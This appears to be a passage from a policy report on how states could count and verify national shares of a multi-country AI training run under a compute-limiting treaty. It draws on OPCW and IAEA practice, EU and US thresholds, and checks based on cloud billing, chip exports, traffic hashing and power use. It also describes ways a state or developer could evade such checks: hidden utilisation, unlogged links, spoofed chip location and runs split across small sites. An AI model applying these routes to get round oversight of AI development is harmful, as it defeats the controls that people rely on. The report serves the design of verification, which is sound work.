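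A state can leave a query unresolved for years. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah, a district of Damascus. The OPCW exchanged letters with the Syrian government about it and raised it again during an inspection in November 2024, but still lacked the information it needed to close the matter. Member states had suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, but that did not produce the answers either. None of them requested a challenge inspection.

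After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate with the OPCW. Syria had declared 26 locations related to chemical weapons, but the OPCW then learned that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to its report, which Guterres (2025) forwarded in *Letter dated 26 December 2025 from the Secretary-General*. By the time of the report, inspectors had visited 19 locations, 15 of them undeclared, and collected more than 6,000 documents.

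Evidence was sometimes lost despite Syria's cooperation. On 10 December 2025, the OPCW repeated its request that Syria leave declared and suspected sites intact and record any movement of material. On 24 December, someone removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. The OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors who arrived in late January found the cylinders gone and more than a dozen large storage containers for chemical precursors empty. Syrian officials opened an investigation and said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed the cylinders.

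In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions that the old government had hidden, according to the foreign minister in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria regained its rights in the OPCW on 9 July. In August, Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026)). The bombs were unfilled (Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*).

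Even so, Defence24 still counts only seven of the 26 issues as resolved. Better access has so far led to more additions to the declaration than resolved issues, as is natural while inspectors are still finding things. In early November, an OPCW team identified more equipment that was probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Later that month, Syria's delegation in The Hague asked for a joint roadmap and a timetable for completing the inspections and destruction (Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*).

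## How a state would count its share of a training run

A state would have to calculate its share of a training run from records of the chips or of the model, because inspectors cannot sample FLOP after the run as they could sample North Korea's plutonium.

### Two methods

Companies can use either kind of record under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how to apply the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

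C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips and H their peak speed in FLOP/s. U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips actually achieve, and L is the time in seconds. Suppose country B hosts 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and a developer uses them for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

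This is close to country B's share in the three-country example. At 35 per cent utilisation, the same chips would perform only 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

Chips don't sustain their peak speed because they have to wait for data from memory and for the results of other calculations. Training a language model typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of that peak, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

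The architecture-based method estimates training compute at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. To calculate its share, a state must count only the tokens that chips in that state processed. If the model has a trillion parameters and the developer's logs show 6.8 trillion tokens in country B, the share is again about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This assumes that each site trains a full copy of the model on its own part of the data. If the developer instead puts different layers of the network in different countries, chips in each country process every token, so each state should count only the parameters on its own chips.

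The rule of six slightly undercounts because it omits the work of comparing each token with the others in a text, and that work grows with the text's length. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 per cent more. The gap is small because very long texts made up only about 5 per cent of the training.

### What the host state can find out by itself

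Without the developer's help, a host state could use only the hardware-based method, and would still need the data centre's operator to cooperate. The operator knows how many chips it has, which type they are and how long the customer used them. The manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, and may regard both as trade secrets.

Utilisation is the difficult part. The developer usually knows it, and Erben and colleagues consider it less sensitive than the details of the model. If the developer refuses to disclose it, country B can only assume that it was between 20 and 60 per cent, which puts the share between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true share must be below 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what the chips would have performed at 100 per cent utilisation.

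Even the European Commission has to guess. In two worked examples it takes the chip-hours that developers published and assumes 50 per cent utilisation.

The operator's monitoring software may not help, because common tools report how much of the time a chip is busy. That figure can be close to 100 per cent while the chip achieves only 40 per cent of its peak speed. In that case, a state that used the reported figure in the formula would declare about two and a half times its true share. If several programs share a chip, the operator cannot measure each one's utilisation separately.

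Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and protects the developer's secrets. They still recommend that developers report both figures, since a large gap between them can reveal a mistake or an omission. But a host state cannot tell from chip-hours how much of the time went into training the model and how much into testing it, and most definitions of training compute treat the two differently.

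### What counts as training

Two states with perfect records could still declare different figures for the same work, as happens with chemical mixtures. The Commission and its expert advisers disagree on several points.

| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | Count every operation equally | The same |
| Generating synthetic data | Count it, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Leave it out if other models could reuse the data |
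| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Include | Include, but small items need no detailed tracking |
| Experiments that only taught the developers something | Leave out | Leave out |
| A model built from several others | Add the compute of all of them | Depends on how the developer combined them |

**Number formats.** An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones. Counting operations in both formats equally is defensible, because Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision. But the state has to know which format the developer used. If country B's chips ran at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, its share would be 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would declare about half that if it used the 16-bit peak in its calculation.

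Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to 0.16 for some experimental models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. They base this figure on the energy the operations use, which contradicts their own advice to count all operations equally. A state that used 0.16 would declare about a fortieth of the compute that the rule of six gives.

**Restarts.** Developers regularly save a copy of the model so they can return to it if something goes wrong. Suppose a run in country B fails on day 20 and the developer goes back to the copy from day 15. The five days of lost work took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 8 per cent of the 60-day total. A count of chip-hours includes this compute, but a count of the tokens that shaped the final model does not. Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded branches, but the Commission's examples of what to leave out don't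 cover this case.

Idle time causes a similar problem. If the chips are idle for six of the 60 days and run at 40 per cent utilisation on the others, the state's share is 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's formula gives this answer only if the state averages utilisation over all 60 days or leaves out the six idle days. Ordinary breakdowns matter much less. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent.

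**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The Commission counts the compute for generating all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10.

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 takes 60. The Commission would count all 260 units, or only 60 if the developer made the data public. Erben and colleagues would count 60 if other models could reuse the samples, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists generating synthetic data as part of training.

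The Commission's rule captures more of what went into the model, but it would be hard to apply across borders. If country A's chips generate the data and country B's chips train on them, country A has to declare a share of a run that takes place elsewhere. To the operator in country A, the work may look the same as a chatbot answering customers.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a scoring program rates them, and the developer's software adjusts the model towards the better ones. Generating the answers can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to produce each move and 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a state that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

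Counting the later stages of training matters more than it used to. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It once made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. Epoch AI argues that newer techniques use significant compute and often go uncounted. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 per cent for the later stages of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

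Erben and colleagues would still exempt techniques from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20 per cent of the total compute. They reason that compute thresholds only need to distinguish orders of magnitude. This exemption is too loose for a limit on the sum of several states' shares, though it may be good enough for deciding which companies a domestic law covers. If each state in the three-country example left out 20 per cent, the declared total would fall from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the run would appear to comply with the limit.

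A developer can train ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combine them into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The Commission's rule would count all ten, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, at 10²⁵ FLOP. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but see no evidence yet that anyone does. A treaty would give developers a reason to start, especially if the ten models were trained in ten countries.

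### Where one run ends

The European Commission counts a model's compute over its whole life, so it does not have to separate one run from the next. That life starts with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by or for the same company, even after the model is on sale. If a company pre-trains a model in country A in 2026 and fine-tunes it in country B in 2027, both states' figures belong to one total. That total can keep growing for years, so a state could not treat its count as final when a run ends.

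The rule changes when a different company does the later work. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals country B's share in the three-country example. A treaty that copied this rule would let a second company add almost that much without becoming responsible for the model.

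Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", raises the same question. The Commission doesn't count the compute for training the teacher towards the student's total. This avoids counting the teacher's compute again for each student, but a student with a low total can still get much of its ability from a very large run in another country.

### Rules that already use compute thresholds

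The table compares the compute thresholds in the laws of the EU, California and New York.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10²⁵ for "systemic risk" | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| What it counts | All compute meant to improve the model before release | The original run and later modifications | The original run and later training |
| Who has duties | Companies that offer the model in the EU | Developers that trained it or began to | Developers active in New York |
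| In force | Since August 2025 | Signed in September 2025 | From January 2027 |

The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps identify general-purpose models. For models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission wants companies to estimate the total before pre-training begins. Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that they will. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the company estimated it. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent.

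California's threshold covers integer as well as floating-point operations, and includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained with integers might exceed California's threshold but argue that it was under the EU's, even though the EU's is lower. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the California law applies to anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, with additional duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the law does not require them to send the state a FLOP count.

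New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California and also counts later training or fine-tuning, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The original version defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million on compute in total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment in March 2026 replaced this test with annual revenue above $500 million. The change brings the two states' definitions closer together. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

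The main change in the EU in 2026 has been in enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A July amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office powers to demand information and conduct inspections (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*).

The Commission has also considered changing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10²⁶, arguing that the current figure would capture too many older models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April, experts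 and EU governments were calling for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

None of these rules would give a state its share of a training run. The EU asks for the total compute that went into a model, wherever the company trained it, and the Commission does not ask for a breakdown by country in its guidelines. A treaty could adopt much of the EU's definition, but it would also have to require developers to record how much of that compute they used in each country.

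### How large the error is

The EU's 30 per cent margin is wide. If country B declares 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10²⁵ to 5.4 × 10²⁵. The Commission allows this partly because companies make some estimates before training is complete. It doesn't say how often an estimate may fall outside the margin. If the margin is two standard errors, the standard error is 15 per cent.

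Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database for which developers had published enough to use both. On average, the two figures for a model differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If both methods are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, this average implies a standard error of roughly 27 per cent for each. The large standard deviation suggests that the two figures differed by much more for a few models than for the rest.

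Outsiders made these comparisons from published details, so a government with access to the developer's logs should do better. But the comparison cannot reveal errors that both methods share. If a developer publishes neither the chip-hours nor the tokens for its reinforcement learning, the two figures may agree closely and both be too low.

Erben and colleagues propose averaging the two figures, but they recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. For estimates of 3 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, these means are 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference is small, but two states could easily follow the same guidance and declare different numbers.

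Estimates are harder still when developers publish little. When the Commission released its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. There was too little public evidence to tell whether those 126, more than a third of the total, were above the threshold.

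The table applies these errors to country B's share. The first row treats every utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent as equally likely. The last row assumes that the developer's logs give the utilisation with a standard error of two percentage points and that everything else is known exactly.

| What the estimate rests on (illustration) | Standard error | In FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and days, with utilisation unknown | 29% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
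| Published details, using one method | about 27% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| The EU's margin, read as two standard errors | 15% | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| The developer's utilisation logs | 5% | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Access to the developer's logs therefore matters more than a better count of the chips. Even with logs, the error is about 50 times the 0.1 per cent error for a cylinder of uranium. The figures in the table also depend on every state defining training the same way. The dispute over synthetic data alone could change a figure by a factor of four, and better measurement would not correct that.

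## What could be checked against a state's compute declaration

A false compute declaration would be harder to notice than a false declaration of uranium or chemicals, because only one state reports each share of a training run. When country A sends a cylinder of uranium to country B, both states report the same quantity. Suppose the true amount is q, country A's report is wrong by a, and country B's is wrong by b. Subtracting one report from the other removes q:

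(q + a) − (q + b) = a − b

The verification body doesn't need to know how much uranium the cylinder contains. If the result is far from zero, at least one report is wrong.

The shares of a training run are different quantities, and the body has to add them. If three countries used q₁, q₂ and q₃, and their declarations are wrong by a, b and c, it gets:

(q₁ + a) + (q₂ + b) + (q₃ + c) = true total + (a + b + c)

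The body sees only the sum, so it cannot separate the error from the true total. In the three-country example, country C's failure to report makes the sum 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP too low, and the body cannot detect this from the other two countries' figures.

The OPCW's long list of discrepancies at least shows that states disagree on 70 per cent of larger chemical transfers. A body that only added up compute shares could receive equally poor declarations and never find a mismatch.

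A compute treaty would therefore have to create a second record of the same quantity, kept separately by another party. There are five main candidates.

| Second record | Who keeps it | What it measures | Could it expose a silent state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's total | The company that trains the model | FLOP in the whole run | Yes, if the total is honest |
| Cloud records | The provider and its customer | Chip-hours | Yes, if the customer is in another state |
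| Chip exports | Manufacturers, exporters and their governments | Chips delivered | Only that it has chips |
| Traffic logs | The sites at both ends of a link | Data exchanged | Yes, if another site logs the link |
| Electricity use | The utility or the data centre | Energy | Only if outsiders can measure it |

### The developer's total

The developer has the most complete count, because its engineers have to coordinate every site where the model is trained. If a treaty required the developer to declare its total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP directly to the verification body, the body could subtract the amounts countries A and B had declared and ask where the missing 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP were performed.

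This works only if the errors are small. If the total and the shares have independent standard errors of 5 per cent, roughly what a developer's utilisation logs would allow, the missing share is about 4.4 standard errors and hard to overlook. If the errors are 15 per cent, one reading of the EU's permitted margin, the missing share is only 1.5 standard errors, which honest mistakes could explain.

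But the errors would often not be independent. If country B takes its share from the developer's logs, its figure will agree with the developer's total even when the logs are wrong, just as a fuel factory's report agrees with the sender's weight if the factory copied it. A developer that wanted to hide the site in country C could also leave it out of the total. The total is an independent check only if states calculate their shares from something else, such as the data centre operator's chip-hours.

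An inspector with access to the finished model can partly check the declaration by counting the model's parameters. The model does not show how many tokens the chips processed in training, so the inspector still depends on the developer's records for that number.

### The cloud provider's records

Cloud companies normally charge for AI chips by the hour, so the provider and the customer both have a record of the chip-hours. Country B's 20,000 chips, running for 60 days, would appear as 28.8 million chip-hours in the provider's accounts and on the customer's invoices. A billing error would cost one of them money, so that party has a reason to correct it.

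If the customer is in another country, these records come close to the double reporting of shipments. At the same speed and utilisation, country C's share takes about 20.8 million chip-hours. Even if C declared nothing, country A could report that a company in A had bought that many chip-hours in C. A treaty could treat the purchase as trade, with C exporting computing and A importing it. Reporting would then have some of the same problems as in the chemical trade, since a customer who buys through a reseller in a fourth country may name the reseller's country instead of the one with the chips.

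Chip-hours are easy to count but only loosely related to FLOP. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose comparing the chip-hours a data centre has used with the number its declared work should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

At 40 per cent utilisation, a chip in country B performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so B's declaration of about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP accounts for nearly all its chip-hours. If B declared only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 8 million chip-hours would be unaccounted for.

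But the verifier has to estimate the utilisation. If it assumes 40 per cent and the developer secretly achieves 50, the chips perform 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer can hide a fifth of the work without leaving any hours unexplained. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent to prevent this, an honest developer that achieves only 40 cannot account for a fifth of its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, and helping slower developers reach it. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology to a potential rival.

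Auditors could compare the capacity that cloud providers assign with what customers say they use. However, a provider and its customer could collude, for example by recording training as the work of answering chatbot users. When a company trains on its own chips, it has no outside provider to contradict it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate audits of cloud capacity as moderately effective, but regulators do not yet use them to verify export controls.

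### Chips exported and chips installed

Chip manufacturers and exporters know where they sent their chips, and these companies are often in a different country from the data centre. Their records show capacity, which gives only an upper limit on the compute used, because the chips may have stood idle for much of the time.

Export records are more useful for finding chips that no state has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total. They expect researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, but if each is as fast as an H100, country C could perform its share with only about 14,500 of them running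 for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

Broken chips explain only small gaps between exports and installed stock. In a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, which would be 90 chips a year in a fleet of 20,000. Resale can cause much larger gaps. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export filings show total past shipments, not what a data centre has now. Chips are also harder to trace once a foreign company resells them.

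Serial numbers are weak evidence that a chip is where it should be. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and replace them with non-working replicas that had manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. A better test is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with a secret key stored inside. Inspectors could also select chips at random and require their owners to deliver them to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

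Another method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to obscure the chip's position, or use fast private lines to make the chip seem closer than it would over the ordinary internet. Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. A bill that would require location checks on exported chips passed a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2026.

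Most countries import their chips, so export records provide a check that is independent of the declaring state. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, so its production records could be used to check even the United States' declaration. A state that makes its own AI chips, as China does, could falsify both the production record and the list of installed chips.

### Traffic between sites

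Sites that train one model together have to exchange results, and both ends of a link can log the data. This would recreate the double entry of nuclear accounting, since country C's site should have a matching receipt for everything country A's site sends. If C declares nothing, A's log still contains a record of traffic with a site in C.

The logs can record hashes of the data instead of the data itself. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct a complex file from its code alone. If the hashes logged at two sites match, both sites handled the same data.

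Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that would hash the content of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The gateway sends the hashes to the verifier over an optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the data centre's operator a copy of that light, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Later, the verifier chooses hashes at random and the operator has to produce the original data for a confidential check. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one:

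1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for data centres that serve AI models to customers. It could match the logs of two training sites only if both sites divided the data into the same pieces before hashing. The IAEA has a similar problem when a factory combines two deliveries, but its analysts can add the weights, whereas adding two hashes does not give the hash of the combined message.

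Matching logs would be strong evidence that two sites took part in the same run, but they would be a poor measure of compute. The size of each model update the sites exchange depends on the number of parameters, not on how many tokens the chips have processed since the last exchange.

To falsify the record, a state could send data through an unlogged cable or have someone carry it out on disks. The gateway's designers assume that someone is guarding the building against this. If only one state cheats, the site at the other end still has an accurate log, but two states that collude could keep the link out of both logs.

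### Electricity use

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so Country B's 20,000 chips would use about 28.8 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. The utility records electricity use for billing, and sensors inside the data centre could measure it in more detail.

Meters are accurate, but converting energy into FLOP is difficult. In the illustration, each joule yields about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. That rate depends on the number format, how much data the chips move, their clock speed and their temperature. Chips also use power while idle. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. If the verifier's conversion rate is wrong by 20 per cent, its FLOP estimate is wrong by the same proportion.

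Baker and colleagues think a good model of a chip could keep the error small when the type of work is known. But the same power readings may fit either one amount of training or a different amount of chatbot use. Measuring each chip's power separately would exclude the power used by cooling and other equipment, but could require new sensors inside thousands of servers.

A state could hide a generator or a second power cable, or order its utility to change the bills. Outsiders can partly check for this using satellite images, because large sites need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of these images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts, and at 40 per cent utilisation it would need about 87 days to perform country C's share. Steady power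 demand does not prove that a site is training AI, since it can also come from cryptocurrency mining. The US government has identified 137 mining sites, with an estimated combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

### Published proposals

Researchers have been working on these checks for only a few years. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep enough records to show inspectors how training had produced each snapshot, and governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could collect a large number of chips in secret. Snapshots could also help identify a run spread over several countries. If two sites train copies of one model and regularly synchronise them, snapshots taken just after an exchange should be nearly identical.

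Baker and colleagues propose a broader system in a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review. Organisations would declare the large collections of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Chips in many places would count as one collection if a single organisation controlled them, which suits a company training in three countries. The verifier would then check that the declared work had taken place and followed the rules. It would also look for undeclared work in known data centres and for undeclared chips. If country C had declared its chips but not its share of the run, the verifier should find the omission when it looked for undeclared work. If country C had hidden the chips too, the verifier would have to find them first.

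The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human sources could be especially useful against a state that declares nothing. Published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. An engineer in country A who worked with a site in C would know about the site whatever C's government declared. To protect whistleblowers, a treaty could require companies to send many employees on regular visits to an office secured by the verifier, so that an employer could not tell who had made a report. A small, loyal group might still keep a training run secret, and automation could reduce the number of people who know about it.

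Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include inspectors on site, and five include reports of compute use. Four set a limit on training, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would monitor training above 10²² FLOP, ban it above 10²⁴, and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. Its drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but chose to limit the number of operations because it is easier to define and measure. In the three-country example, each country's share would exceed the limit by itself, so the verification body could establish a violation without adding the shares.

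States could use only a few of these measures soon.

| Measure | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Possible now, but labour-intensive |
| US records of chip exports | In use, but not a list of installed chips |
| Locating chips by reply time | Prototype; Nvidia is developing a version |
| Confidential tests inside secure chips | Pilot project; security still doubtful |
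| International chip registry | Proposed |
| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Designed |
| FLOP estimates from power sensors | Proposed; needs more research |
| Neutral data centre for checking secret data | Proposed |

The pilot tested AI models for safety problems without exposing confidential data. The UK's AI Security Institute ran it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. The pilot did not measure anyone's training compute.

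*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classifies physical inspection as deployable now. But the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. An ordinary inspection would confirm only that the chips are present.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical measures until research advances substantially. A treaty signed now would have to rely mainly on inspections, people and paperwork.

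### Training with little communication

Traffic logs would be less useful if sites could train one model together while exchanging little data. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and a site sends two bytes per parameter at every exchange, which makes two terabytes (TB) each time. The table shows how much data the site would send in 60 days if each training step took ten seconds.

| Exchange (illustration) | Exchanges in 60 days | Total data | Average rate |
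|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 518,400 | about 1,000,000 TB | 1,600 gigabits per second |
| Every 500 steps | about 1,040 | about 2,100 TB | 3.2 gigabits per second |
| Once a day | 60 | 120 TB | 0.2 gigabits per second |

Exchanging data at every training step would fill sixteen 100-gigabit-per-second links, a typical size at the edge of a data centre. Exchanging it every 500 steps would average 3.2 gigabits per second, about 3 per cent of one link, and could easily be mistaken for ordinary commercial traffic. Streaming a chatbot's answers takes roughly 200 bytes per token, according to Cankaya and colleagues, so a service sending about two million tokens a second would use the same bandwidth.

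It is uncertain how far developers can reduce communication without harming a very large model. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many data centres will lose little efficiency, but they do so to test their proposals under difficult conditions. Baker and colleagues refer to the growing success of such training, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth methods to make compute limits harder to enforce.

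The verifier could still match hashes if there were less traffic. If two sites exchange data 1,040 times, their logs should contain 1,040 matching pairs. The objection therefore applies to a verifier who looks for unusually heavy traffic, but not to one who has a complete log of the content.

Keeping the log complete becomes harder, though. If the sites exchange data once a day, someone can carry each two-terabyte update on a disk. Developers can also train several models separately, with the sites exchanging nothing until the models are combined at the end. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that two sites did not work together.

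The other records would still be useful, because every site needs chips, electricity and staff however rarely it communicates. But less communication makes it easier to divide a training run among small sites. If country B spread its 20,000 chips over 20 buildings, each building would draw about one megawatt and could use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Satellites would probably miss these buildings, so the verifier would depend more on export records and whistleblowers.

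### Whether states would share the data

Some states classify even their yearly totals for industrial chemicals, so they would be very unlikely to give a rival detailed records of their most advanced AI projects. Baker and colleagues reply that the location and ownership of chips are less sensitive than what the chips do. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

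Records of use are a greater problem, because checking them thoroughly can require the model's parameters, training data and code. Harack and colleagues propose a system that would keep all of these from the verifier. During training, the data centre would send the verifier only hashes or similar codes. The developer would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both states had helped to build and secure, where computers would check the data against the codes and test whether the work had followed the rules. To total training compute, these computers could also check the FLOP count and release only the confirmed figure and an identifier for the run, so a rival would learn roughly how large the run was but not how to repeat it.

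The cost of storing the data should not be a serious obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data from a model's use would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing it. Security is a harder problem because the neutral data centre would attract governments' best hackers. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies.

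These methods protect commercial secrets better than military ones. Someone still has to search the building for hidden cables and undeclared chips, and a government might refuse to let foreign inspectors into a place where its intelligence service trains models. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, which would make visits easier but not help when the AI work itself is secret.

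Even a secure system might attract few users. Only about a third of the OPCW's member states use its secure electronic channel, though the information it carries is much less sensitive than the records of a frontier training run. Governments would probably find chip export records easier to share, because some already collect them for licensing, but these are among the least useful records for estimating how much training took place.

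## Combining the shares into one total and deciding when to inspect

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10²⁶ FLOP, and requires the developer as well as the host states to declare compute. In units of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the rest of this section uses, the limit is 10. A developer trains one model in five countries over 90 days, and the verification body receives these declarations:

| Source (illustration) | Declared compute | Standard error |
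|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| Country B | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| Country C | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Country D | below 1 | unknown |
| Country E | below 1 | unknown |
| Developer, for the whole run | 11.0 | 0.55 |

The assumed standard errors are 10 per cent for each state and 5 per cent for the developer. Many proposals rely on chips that would meter their own compute, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no such meter is yet good enough for regulators to use, so states would have to work from logs and invoices.

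The body could process these declarations in six steps, each modelled on a nuclear or chemical practice.

| Step | Existing practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the run an identifier | Batch names in nuclear transfers |
| 2. Set one reporting period for every state | The OPCW's adjustment for shipments over the year end |
| 3. Add the shares and combine their errors | The error calculation for several nuclear batches |
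| 4. Compare the sum with the developer's total | The test of a shipper-receiver difference |
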